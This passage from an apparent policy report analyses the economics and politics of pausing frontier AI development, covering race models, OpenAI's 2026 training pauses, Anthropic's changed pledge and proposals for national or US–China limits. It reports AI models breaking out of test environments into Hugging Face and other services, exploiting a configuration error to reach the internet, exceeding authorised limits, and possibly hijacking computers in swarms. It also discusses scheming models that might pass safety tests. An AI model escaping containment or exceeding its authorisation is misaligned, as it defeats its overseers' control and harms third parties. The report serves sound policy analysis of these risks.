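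The original teams also choose only once, whereas companies can watch each other and respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two companies decide when to stop for good. If the danger is low compared with the profits from going further, each continues whatever the other does. If the danger is high, each would rather stop, but only if the other does too. A company that stops first can then count on its rival to follow, provided the rival sees it stop and behaves rationally. If companies learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, or neither trusts the other to respond rationally, both may race until disaster.

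Fudenberg and Koh begin with an exchange from January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join, and said he thought so. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

Fudenberg and Koh's second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), is more encouraging for a company acting alone. In its model, companies can pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the leading company's AI is ahead of safety research, so the danger falls while the leader pauses. If the danger is high enough, the leader can maximise its own profits by pausing until either safety research or its rival catches up. Once the rival has caught up, restraint works only if both companies take part. The paper also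 finds that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new models for a while, because a company that stops cooperating can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts illustrative numbers on the race. Three companies go through the same 18 months as in Gan's other papers, with the same assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. A company accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

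N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of companies and r is the rate at which they discount the future, 0.25% a month. The term κ, set at 0.075, measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of commercial leadership, and π, set at one half, is the share of the industry's value that goes to the leader.

The first part is 0.75%, three times the discount rate, because a company that slows down alone reduces the danger from only one of the three projects. The second part, 7.5%, comes from the incentive to win the prize. A racing company would therefore slow down only if each month of delay reduced the hazard by about 8.3%, while a rule binding all three companies would be worthwhile for them at 0.25%. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies in the race and 81% with four.

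The next table shows what happens when one company holds back and its two rivals respond in their own interest.

| Compute the company uses for capability research | Rivals' response | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three had to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Almost stopping research lowers the risk by 18 points, about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. By the paper's formulas, it also cuts the company's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 1%. The company's expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though its own chance of surviving rises. If the company instead cuts research to 10%, its chance of winning falls to about 19%, but the lower risk makes up for nearly all of that, and its expected payoff falls by only about 2%.

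These figures aren't evidence that real companies are racing mainly for a prize, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that companies would use half their compute for capability research. The payoffs also leave out income from customers. A company that slows its research can use the spare processors to serve more customers, so Gan's model probably overstates the cost of slowing down, at least until customers leave for better AI models.

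### How much lead a company has

A leader can pause without being overtaken only for as long as its lead lasts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of capability. In September 2026 its top two models were two points apart, and the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. The gap was therefore worth

2 ÷ 15 × 52 = about 7 weeks

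That is near the low end of the one to twelve months that the AI 2040 roadmap assumes for a responsible leader, and shorter than the two to nine months in Greenblatt's plan for a company acting alone.

The true lead could be very different, because the index covers only models that outsiders can test. If the leader keeps each new model inside the company for two months longer than its rival does, its real lead is almost 16 weeks. If the rival waits two months longer instead, the apparent leader is nearly two weeks behind. A different choice of tests could also change a gap as small as two points.

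Countries may have much more time than companies. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan cites an AI Futures Project estimate that a rival would need roughly a year to catch up once frontier progress stops. One company's pause does not stop that progress, because the company in second place continues its work. The year is available only if the leading companies stop together, which requires government action or a joint agreement.

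The value of a lead depends on how decisive the race is. In Gan's model, each month of head start improves a company's odds against a rival by about 8%, so giving up seven weeks would barely change who wins. In the kind of fast race that Kokotajlo imagined, giving up the same seven weeks could mean losing almost everything the company stood to win. Companies do not know which kind of race they are in, and those that fear a fast one have a strong reason not to give up any of their lead.

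### What stopping cost in 2026

OpenAI paused training twice within three months. The first pause followed the July attack, in which its models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also broke into four other services. OpenAI responded by immediately halting frontier models in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access.

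OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued while its largest planned run stayed on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

The second stop began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI suspended training and internal use of its most capable models, and resumed both on 1 October, 11 days later. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company barred internet access when it restarted.

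The two stops lasted 25 days in total, about half of a seven-week lead. In Gan's model, falling 25 days behind two equal rivals lowers a company's chance of winning from 33.3% to 32.0%. The real delay was probably shorter than 25 days because some research continued in August, though some projects took longer to restart.

OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. It says monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. A company that spends $500 million running models in training and tests that require monitoring would therefore pay about $100 million more. That expense continues after training resumes, so over several years it could easily exceed the cost of the stops.

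OpenAI had no obvious loss of sales. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion at the end of September. A figure reported in mid-August was over $40 billion, though the two may not be comparable. OpenAI lost its share of first place on an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, but this was only two days after the September stop began, too soon for the stop to be the cause.

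OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI earns nothing from customers on a withheld model, and it may have to repeat part of the training. But customers would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a purely commercial company might have made the same decision.

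Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer and reassigned about 150 engineers. That is equal to a quarter of the number of people who worked on technical AI safety worldwide in 2025, by this report's earlier estimate. The move shows how quickly a large developer can redirect staff when it considers a problem urgent, though these engineers could not necessarily do alignment research.

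### Security repairs or alignment research

OpenAI seems to have used most of the time it gained to improve security. In August it isolated its research systems from the internet, removed shared services that an attacker could exploit and extended its monitoring. During the September stop, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems before restarting.

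NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. So even the security work was probably incomplete after 11 days.

Security matters for alignment because it limits the harm a misaligned model can do while researchers study it, but it does not give the model better goals. A company could fix every security flaw its agents found without learning any more about why they had tried to escape.

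The August stop included some alignment work. OpenAI moved safety and alignment projects to the secure systems first, and said it would hold the largest run until smaller ones had produced more evidence of good behaviour. It also began applying its alignment methods at more stages of training, and increased the compute it uses to understand how its models reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). These changes could last much longer than the stop. But two weeks, though long enough to run more tests, is far too short for the serial research that Soares describes.

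The stops are good evidence that a leading company can halt its most important work for a few weeks and survive commercially. They are much weaker evidence about a six-month pause. Both followed embarrassing failures that gave the company reasons to stop whether or not it cared about superintelligence, and both ended before any rival could use them to gain a large lead.

### Anthropic's changed pledge

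Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, even if it had to pause alone. It removed that promise in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor described the change as a way to avoid slowing development.

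The race models support a reasonable defence of this. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a company that is ahead may pause alone, but a company level with its rival holds back only if the rival does too. If a pause gave the lead to a less careful developer, the old promise could have increased the danger. Anthropic might also have broken the promise when the time came, leaving anyone who relied on it worse off than with an honest statement.

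Leads are now so short, however, that Anthropic could nearly always say its lead was not "significant" under the new condition, and commercial pressure gives it a strong reason to interpret the word strictly. The pledge therefore constrains Anthropic least in a close race, which is when the models predict the most danger.

Removing the promise to stop alone may also have made joint restraint harder. In *Racing to Ruin*, companies stop only if they have enough trust that their rivals will too, and a public promise to stop alone is one of the few ways a company can earn that trust. Anthropic and OpenAI both voluntarily paused some training within months of the change, so Transformer's headline about it, "The end of voluntary pauses", was too strong. But they made those decisions at the time, and nobody could have held them to a pause in advance.

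### Stopping and being overtaken

A company could also stop building stronger models and accept that others will pass it. It could then use all its research compute for safety and give the results to whoever builds the most capable systems. Stopping would also send governments and rivals a signal that is hard to dismiss as marketing, because the company would be sacrificing its own future.

In Gan's model, a company that moved all its capability compute to safety would increase its safety compute elevenfold, from 5% to 55% of the total. Because of diminishing returns, its safety knowledge would grow only about 2.2 times as fast. That is still a large gain, but it protects people only if rivals use what the company learns, and they won't if the alignment tax is high.

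The effect of one company stopping also depends on how much of the hazard it causes. If each of the three companies causes a third of the hazard and one stops altogether while the others continue at the same speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 60%. If the company that stops was careful and caused only a tenth of the hazard, the chance falls only to 71%. Stopping is therefore least effective for the most responsible companies, which are the most likely to consider it.

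A company that stops alone could even increase the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of risky technology races between states, finds that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. If the leader stops, the laggard can catch up. If companies behave the same way, stopping could lead a cautious rival to start taking risks.

Any developer can use this argument to justify staying in the race, including those that wrongly believe they are more careful than their rivals. A company that wants to be believed should say in advance what evidence would persuade it to stop. Otherwise it is hard to tell whether the company is staying in front for safety or simply because it wants to win.

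Few chief executives would agree to let competitors overtake them. Investors paid for a chance at leadership, researchers could leave for companies that still build frontier models, and falling sales would eventually reduce the money for safety work. Axios quotes Pachocki as saying that OpenAI needs to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", which is a reason to keep its models strong enough to defend against others.

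### What lowers the cost to a company

Customers pay for safety they can see, so a developer that delays a release to make an agent more reliable recovers some of the cost. Customers are unlikely to pay much to have a model tested for scheming.

Legal liability could give a developer a financial reason to prevent harm to other people. In the first section's example, a developer lost money on $1 billion of safety work that prevented $20 billion of damage. If courts would have made it pay for more than 5% of that damage, the work would have been profitable. Liability suits accidents like the Hugging Face attack, where a victim can sue. It does little to deter the largest catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it owns and there would be no courts after human extinction.

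Incidents might also hurt careless companies directly. Because of the July attack, OpenAI lost weeks of research time, greatly increased its monitoring and had the embarrassment of telling more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It therefore has good reason to spend more on security. But if its revenue kept rising, as Axios reported, customers did little to punish it.

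One experiment gives some reason to doubt that larger private penalties would be enough. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired more than 300 people in a game where each repeatedly chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff, but it also increased that player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%.

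Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. They also seemed to take more risks when they were behind, though that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers looked for both patterns after their original predictions had failed. A game for small stakes is weak evidence about a company with thousands of staff. But if companies respond the same way, a careless developer that loses its lead because of an accident could become more reckless as it tries to catch up.

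## What governments would have to agree to, and how the scenarios compare

A company that slows down alone gains weeks or months before a rival passes it. A government could gain more time by slowing every company in its country at once, and the US and Chinese governments together could slow most of the world's frontier development. Proposals under discussion in 2026 included a national slowdown that would gain a year or two, a US–China deal that would gain ten years, and a halt that might last decades. Longer delays need more people to agree, and those people have less reason to trust one another.

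### A brake within one country

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon more than 1,200. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", because society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

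Executives might want a common rule because it would let them slow down without losing ground to one another, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' open letter, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Their endorsements are weak evidence that they would accept a real limit, because the letter didn't contain one.

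In September, Amodei called for an immediate slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that the Hugging Face attack showed what misaligned agents could do together. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet by hijacking computers. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He considers current models worth studying, so he believes even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

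His plan has three steps. Frontier companies would first give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have, so that the evaluators can check whether the companies keep their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This needs government support because some of these agreements would be legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI promised to match it.

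On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its terms. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, but could use it for safety work immediately. Regulators would also stop models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei does not propose values for these thresholds.

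Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI started improving itself in earnest. The table shows how much delay each waiting period would add under that assumption.

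| Wait after each new model | Total delay if capability research stops during the wait | Total delay if it continues at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 60 days | 12 months | 6 months |
| 90 days | 18 months | 9 months |

The last column is closer to present conditions, because a company can keep working during the wait with people and older models. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, in The Straits Times, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, so a company that gave up all this help would still work at about half speed. Once AI does most of the research, losing the newest model will matter more, and the delay will approach that in the middle column. The wait also sets a minimum time for each generation, which could be valuable if an AI system would otherwise build its successor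 in a week. But a 14-day wait cannot provide anything close to the extra year that Amodei wants.

Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. That delay gains at least as much time as six 14-day waits at half speed, which gain one week each.

### Checking and enforcing a national brake

A regulator would have to verify that companies did not use a new model for capability research during the wait. This would be difficult because safety work is exempt and is hard to tell apart from capability research. The regulator would also have to measure whether safety had kept up with capability, which depends on tests that a scheming model might pass.

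Some of the checking has begun. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six METR researchers have had access similar to employees' at Anthropic since mid-October. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not fully kept their promises, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that written risk assessments would restrain a company that wanted to get around them. But a national regulator can at least require access and punish lies, so a company's promise is much easier to verify than a foreign government's.

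The companies and their investors would lose income while they waited, and the companies could all fall behind China. In May 2026, Axios reported a US Commerce Department finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind the American frontier. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, they would catch up once the United States had delayed its own progress by about eight months in total. The AI Futures Project's estimate is roughly a year, but both figures are shorter than the full two years.

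To gain the second year, the US government would have to widen the lead or persuade China to slow down too. Amodei wants to widen it, and supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China and strengthening protection against the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Each month these measures add to the lead is another month American companies could spend on safety. But they also give the Chinese government a reason to see pacing as a way of keeping China behind, which makes his third step harder.

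In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend preparing for pacing, because a government that waits until the danger is clear will not have the means to act. They are not sure that pacing itself would do more good than harm, since a government could design the rules badly. They suggest, among other measures, making automated AI research more visible to officials and developing better ways to verify agreements. They chose measures that would cost little, or bring other benefits, even if the danger never arrived.

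The US government has agreed to much less than Amodei proposes. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies promised to monitor their models, assign an internal team to check the controls, bring in an independent auditor and have a board committee oversee the process. The accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), although it includes a clause that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

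The accord does not include a speed limit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. Each company can therefore hire its own auditor and negotiate what the auditor will see. Still, the accord could help train the people a later law would need to inspect frontier developers.

### What Plan A would require

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, a scenario called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The governments might not have long to negotiate. In his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, gave about a 50% chance that companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028.

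*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by Scott Alexander, describes how the deal comes about. Alexander contributed some of the writing to Plan A. In the late 2020s, several alarming advances convince American officials that the situation is getting out of control. Their analysts keep telling them that China will continue if the United States slows down alone, so the two governments set up a joint system of regulation.

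The parts of this system depend on one another. The governments ban runaway automation of AI research, in which AI systems improve their successors faster than people can follow. They track AI chips and inspect the data centres that house them, so that each side knows how much research the other could be doing. Developers publish their research, which lets either government see a dangerous line of work and try to negotiate a ban on it.

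No court can enforce such a deal against a superpower, so in the scenario each side keeps the means to destroy the other's AI data centres. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". A government that openly broke the deal would risk losing the data centres it needed to benefit from breaking it.

Open research also lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. This reduces the danger that one company or country will gain control of everyone else, and gives outside researchers a chance to find mistakes. But a hidden project can use the best published methods too, so the deal depends heavily on finding the chips.

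### Hidden chips and better algorithms

Alexander's post includes an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. How much the other 1.5% matters depends on how much capability research everyone else is doing. Suppose declared data centres may use 5% of their compute for this research, as in one domestic rule the AI Futures Project has considered. A hidden project with all the missing chips would then have about 30% as much compute for capability research as the rest of the world. Under a complete halt, it would have no legal competitors.

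The missing chips would probably belong to many different owners, so this is close to the worst case. They would also matter less over time if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory. If the world's total compute doubled each year, chips that made up 1.5% of it at the start would make up less than 0.2% after three years. Their share would not shrink this way if governments stopped chip production.

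Inspectors also have to find a hidden project before it succeeds. Suppose they have a 10% chance of discovering it each month. A project that needs 12 months to catch up then has a 28% chance of staying hidden. In Gan's model, growing compute cuts the catch-up time to 5.7 months after a two-year pause, which raises the chance of staying hidden to 55%. Inspectors would have to keep getting better at detection to stop that chance from rising.

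Better algorithms may be a bigger problem than hidden chips, because critics of chip limits expect developers to get the same capability from less computing power. Suppose a dangerous system would need 100,000 chips today. If that requirement fell by two thirds every year, the system would need two chips after ten years, and nobody could find every pair of chips. If it only halved every two years, the system would still need more than 3,000 chips after ten years, which would be much easier to find.

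No one knows how fast algorithms would improve under a deal. Past progress depended partly on large experiments, which the deal would restrict. But AI systems that help with research could speed progress up, and open publication would spread each improvement. Limits on chips can therefore delay superintelligence but probably can't hold it back indefinitely unless governments also limit research. Plan A and the proposals for a longer halt both include limits on research.

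It is doubtful that governments could verify much of this now. They could count the chips in large data centres whose owners cooperate, but it is harder to find out what those chips are doing, especially if the owner wants to keep military or commercial secrets. The employees' letter and Fist and colleagues both call for more work on verification tools, which suggests that the existing ones are not good enough for two governments that distrust each other.

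Even a perfect inspection system would not determine how governments respond to what it finds. Officials might approve a dangerous project because they want it to succeed, or a president might go ahead anyway and dare the other side to start destroying data centres. The threat of such attacks works only if each government believes the other would carry them out over a violation that might look small at the time.

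### What Plan A gives up

Plan A forgoes superintelligence for ten years, but Rodriguez and Cox say the economy would still roughly double every year. According to a footnote in the scenario, which a reader quotes under the AI Futures Project's announcement, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. That is about 70% a year, or a doubling every 16 months, so "every year" slightly overstates the growth if it refers to the whole decade. Both rates are far above the 10% growth that Jones chose as a generous assumption.

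These numbers come from the planners' own economic model, and nothing similar has ever happened. If growth were 5% a year, output would rise by 63% over the decade and the cost of waiting for superintelligence would look much larger.

In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, but the average person still becomes about 200 times richer, largely because everyone receives a "Citizen's Dividend". People without work would be much worse off if the government paid too little or stopped paying. They would probably face the same problem sooner without a deal, so much of the problem comes from AI itself.

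Plan A's terms would require the leading companies to publish the research that keeps them ahead and let competitors copy it. The US government would give up the country's lead over China, and the Chinese government would have to admit inspectors and leave its data centres open to attack. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers", and the growth figures support him, but the companies and agencies with the most power today would be among the losers.

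The politics may be the weakest part of the plan. Semafor's article compares them to a fairy tale. The reader who quoted the footnote argues that a government convinced of the danger would take over the AI companies rather than sign a deal that left them in private hands. American presidents already have some legal powers they could use to do this. Nationalisation might make the companies easier to control, but it would also put the most capable AI under military secrecy, which is hard to reconcile with open research.

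The planners do not expect governments to adopt Plan A. According to Timewell, they give it a 3–15% chance, and give Plan D, a race at full speed, a 25–50% chance. They also consider sabotaging China's projects to gain time (Plan B) and using part of the American lead for safety (Plan C). Lawfare says Kokotajlo has already revised his estimate for Plan A. Even a plan with a 15% chance of adoption could be worth preparing for if it greatly reduced the risk.

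Others doubt that ten years would be enough. In Soares's example, some alignment research takes 25 years however many people work on it. If so, work started in 2026 would finish in 2051, eleven years after Plan A allows superintelligence. Governments could extend the deal, but by 2040 many companies would have systems close to the limit, and breaking it would take much less time.

### A halt lasting decades

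Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have drafted an agreement to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it without catastrophic risk. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using current AI systems that are safe. The agreement has no fixed end date and could last several decades, given how difficult MIRI thinks alignment is.

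Plan S in *AI 2040* is also an indefinite halt. It would rule out the new frontier systems that Plan A permits during the 2030s, and much of the growth the planners expect from those systems would be lost. A medical breakthrough that needed a much stronger model would have to wait.

A halt requires broader verification than Plan A. Inspectors can check the size of a training run by tracking chips, but a new algorithm fits on a laptop. Plan A deals with this by making research public. A government enforcing a halt would have a reason to suppress some research, because every published improvement reduces the number of chips a violator needs. It could therefore put university researchers and ordinary programmers under surveillance. Some of them would lose their field of work, and the government could misuse its new powers against people who had nothing to do with AI.

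Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They concede that more capable AI or new development methods could weaken it, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. The risk that it could weaken is a strong argument for acting early if a halt is necessary, because chip limits are most effective while dangerous systems still need enormous data centres.

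The other difficulty is keeping the agreement in force. If it had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, the chance of collapse would be 26% within ten years and 60% within thirty. The main argument against Plan S is that the race would resume after a collapse with a large stockpile of unused chips. Some readers of *AI 2040* suggest preventing this by destroying many of the existing chips or dismantling the factories that make new ones. One of these readers guesses that severe limits on the chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

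Those measures would raise the cost considerably. Chip makers and their investors would lose the most, followed by countries whose economies depend on the chip industry. Businesses would also have fewer processors for the AI systems that remained legal. A halt that allowed chip production to continue would be cheaper but more dangerous when it ended.

Amodei rejects stopping AI as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. As Mowshowitz points out, this reason seems to apply only if the United States or Anthropic stops while China continues. Amodei's other reasons, that AI could bring great benefits and that careful developers can build it safely, would still apply if China stopped too. MIRI disputes that careful developers can build it safely, so the two would still disagree even if they agreed on how to handle China.

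### Where the politics stand

By December 2026, neither government had agreed to slow AI progress. CBS News reported in September that Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". At the signing of the accord, he said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", and predicted that there would probably be no second place. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms Trump offered the companies as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

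Congress may be more willing. Punto Informatico considers a law more likely under the new Democratic majority, though Trump could veto it, and an override would need two thirds of both chambers. Some members want to go much further than Amodei. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". On its own, the bill would bind only the United States, so while the ban lasted, it would face the same problem with China as a slowdown would.

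After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* gave November as the deadline for the next exchange. The channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and it gives officials practice in talking about AI, but it doesn't limit what anyone may build.

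Each government also has an incentive to delay serious negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that an AI safety protocol with China was possible only because the United States was ahead. Chinese leaders could reasonably prefer to wait until they have caught up, since an agreement to stop at present levels would make their eight-month disadvantage permanent. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Plan A removes that objection by letting others catch up, but the United States would have to give up the lead that Bessent thinks makes a deal possible.

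A serious incident could change these positions quickly, as the Hugging Face attack did for many people in the industry. It could also make each government more afraid of falling behind. Working on verification before such an incident would make a deal more likely to succeed, because governments negotiating in a hurry can only agree to limits they already know how to check.

### Five scenarios compared

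The table compares these options with the two that don't need a government: a small safety team whose employer won't slow down, and a leading company willing to use its lead. Entries marked (E) are estimates, and those marked (U) are unknown.

The financial cost is the least certain part. Inspection would probably be cheap. Even 10,000 inspectors at $200,000 each would cost $2 billion a year, about 0.3% of the capital spending that four American companies planned for 2026. The larger cost would come from delayed products and growth, and its size depends on what the forgone systems could have done.

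The estimates of remaining risk come from people who disagree about how hard alignment is, so we can't use them to tell how much safer one option is than another. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. The *AI 2040* planners, who are pessimistic even about a responsible company, might well disagree. Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040*, but his 7% is an estimate for strong international coordination with heavy investment in safety, not for Plan A specifically.

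| | Small team, unwilling company | Willing leader | National brake | US–China deal (Plan A) | Long halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time bought** | None | 1–12 months (E) | 8–12 months, or up to 2 years if China slows or falls further behind (E) | 10 years (E) | Decades (E) |
| **Money** | 1–2% of the company's compute, if OpenAI's former team is typical (E) | About 20% more compute for monitored work (E); lost sales (U) | (U) | (U), though output still grows 200-fold in the 2030s (E) | (U) |
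| **Capability forgone** | Almost none (E) | Up to a year of one company's progress (E) | Up to two years of national progress (E) | Superintelligence until 2040 | Nearly everything beyond current systems |
| **Who must consent** | Managers who allocate processors | Chief executive and board | Congress and the president, or two thirds of Congress | US and Chinese governments, then other countries with many chips | The same governments, then almost any country that could host a hidden project |
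| **Risk that proponents say remains** | (U) | Takeover arguably the most likely outcome (E) | "Very small" with the right choices; no figure (E) | 7% (E) | (U) |
| **Main obstacle** | The company wants the processors for other work | Rivals keep going | Trump's opposition and fear of China | Neither government trusts the other or can yet verify enough | Keeping the ban in force while algorithms improve |
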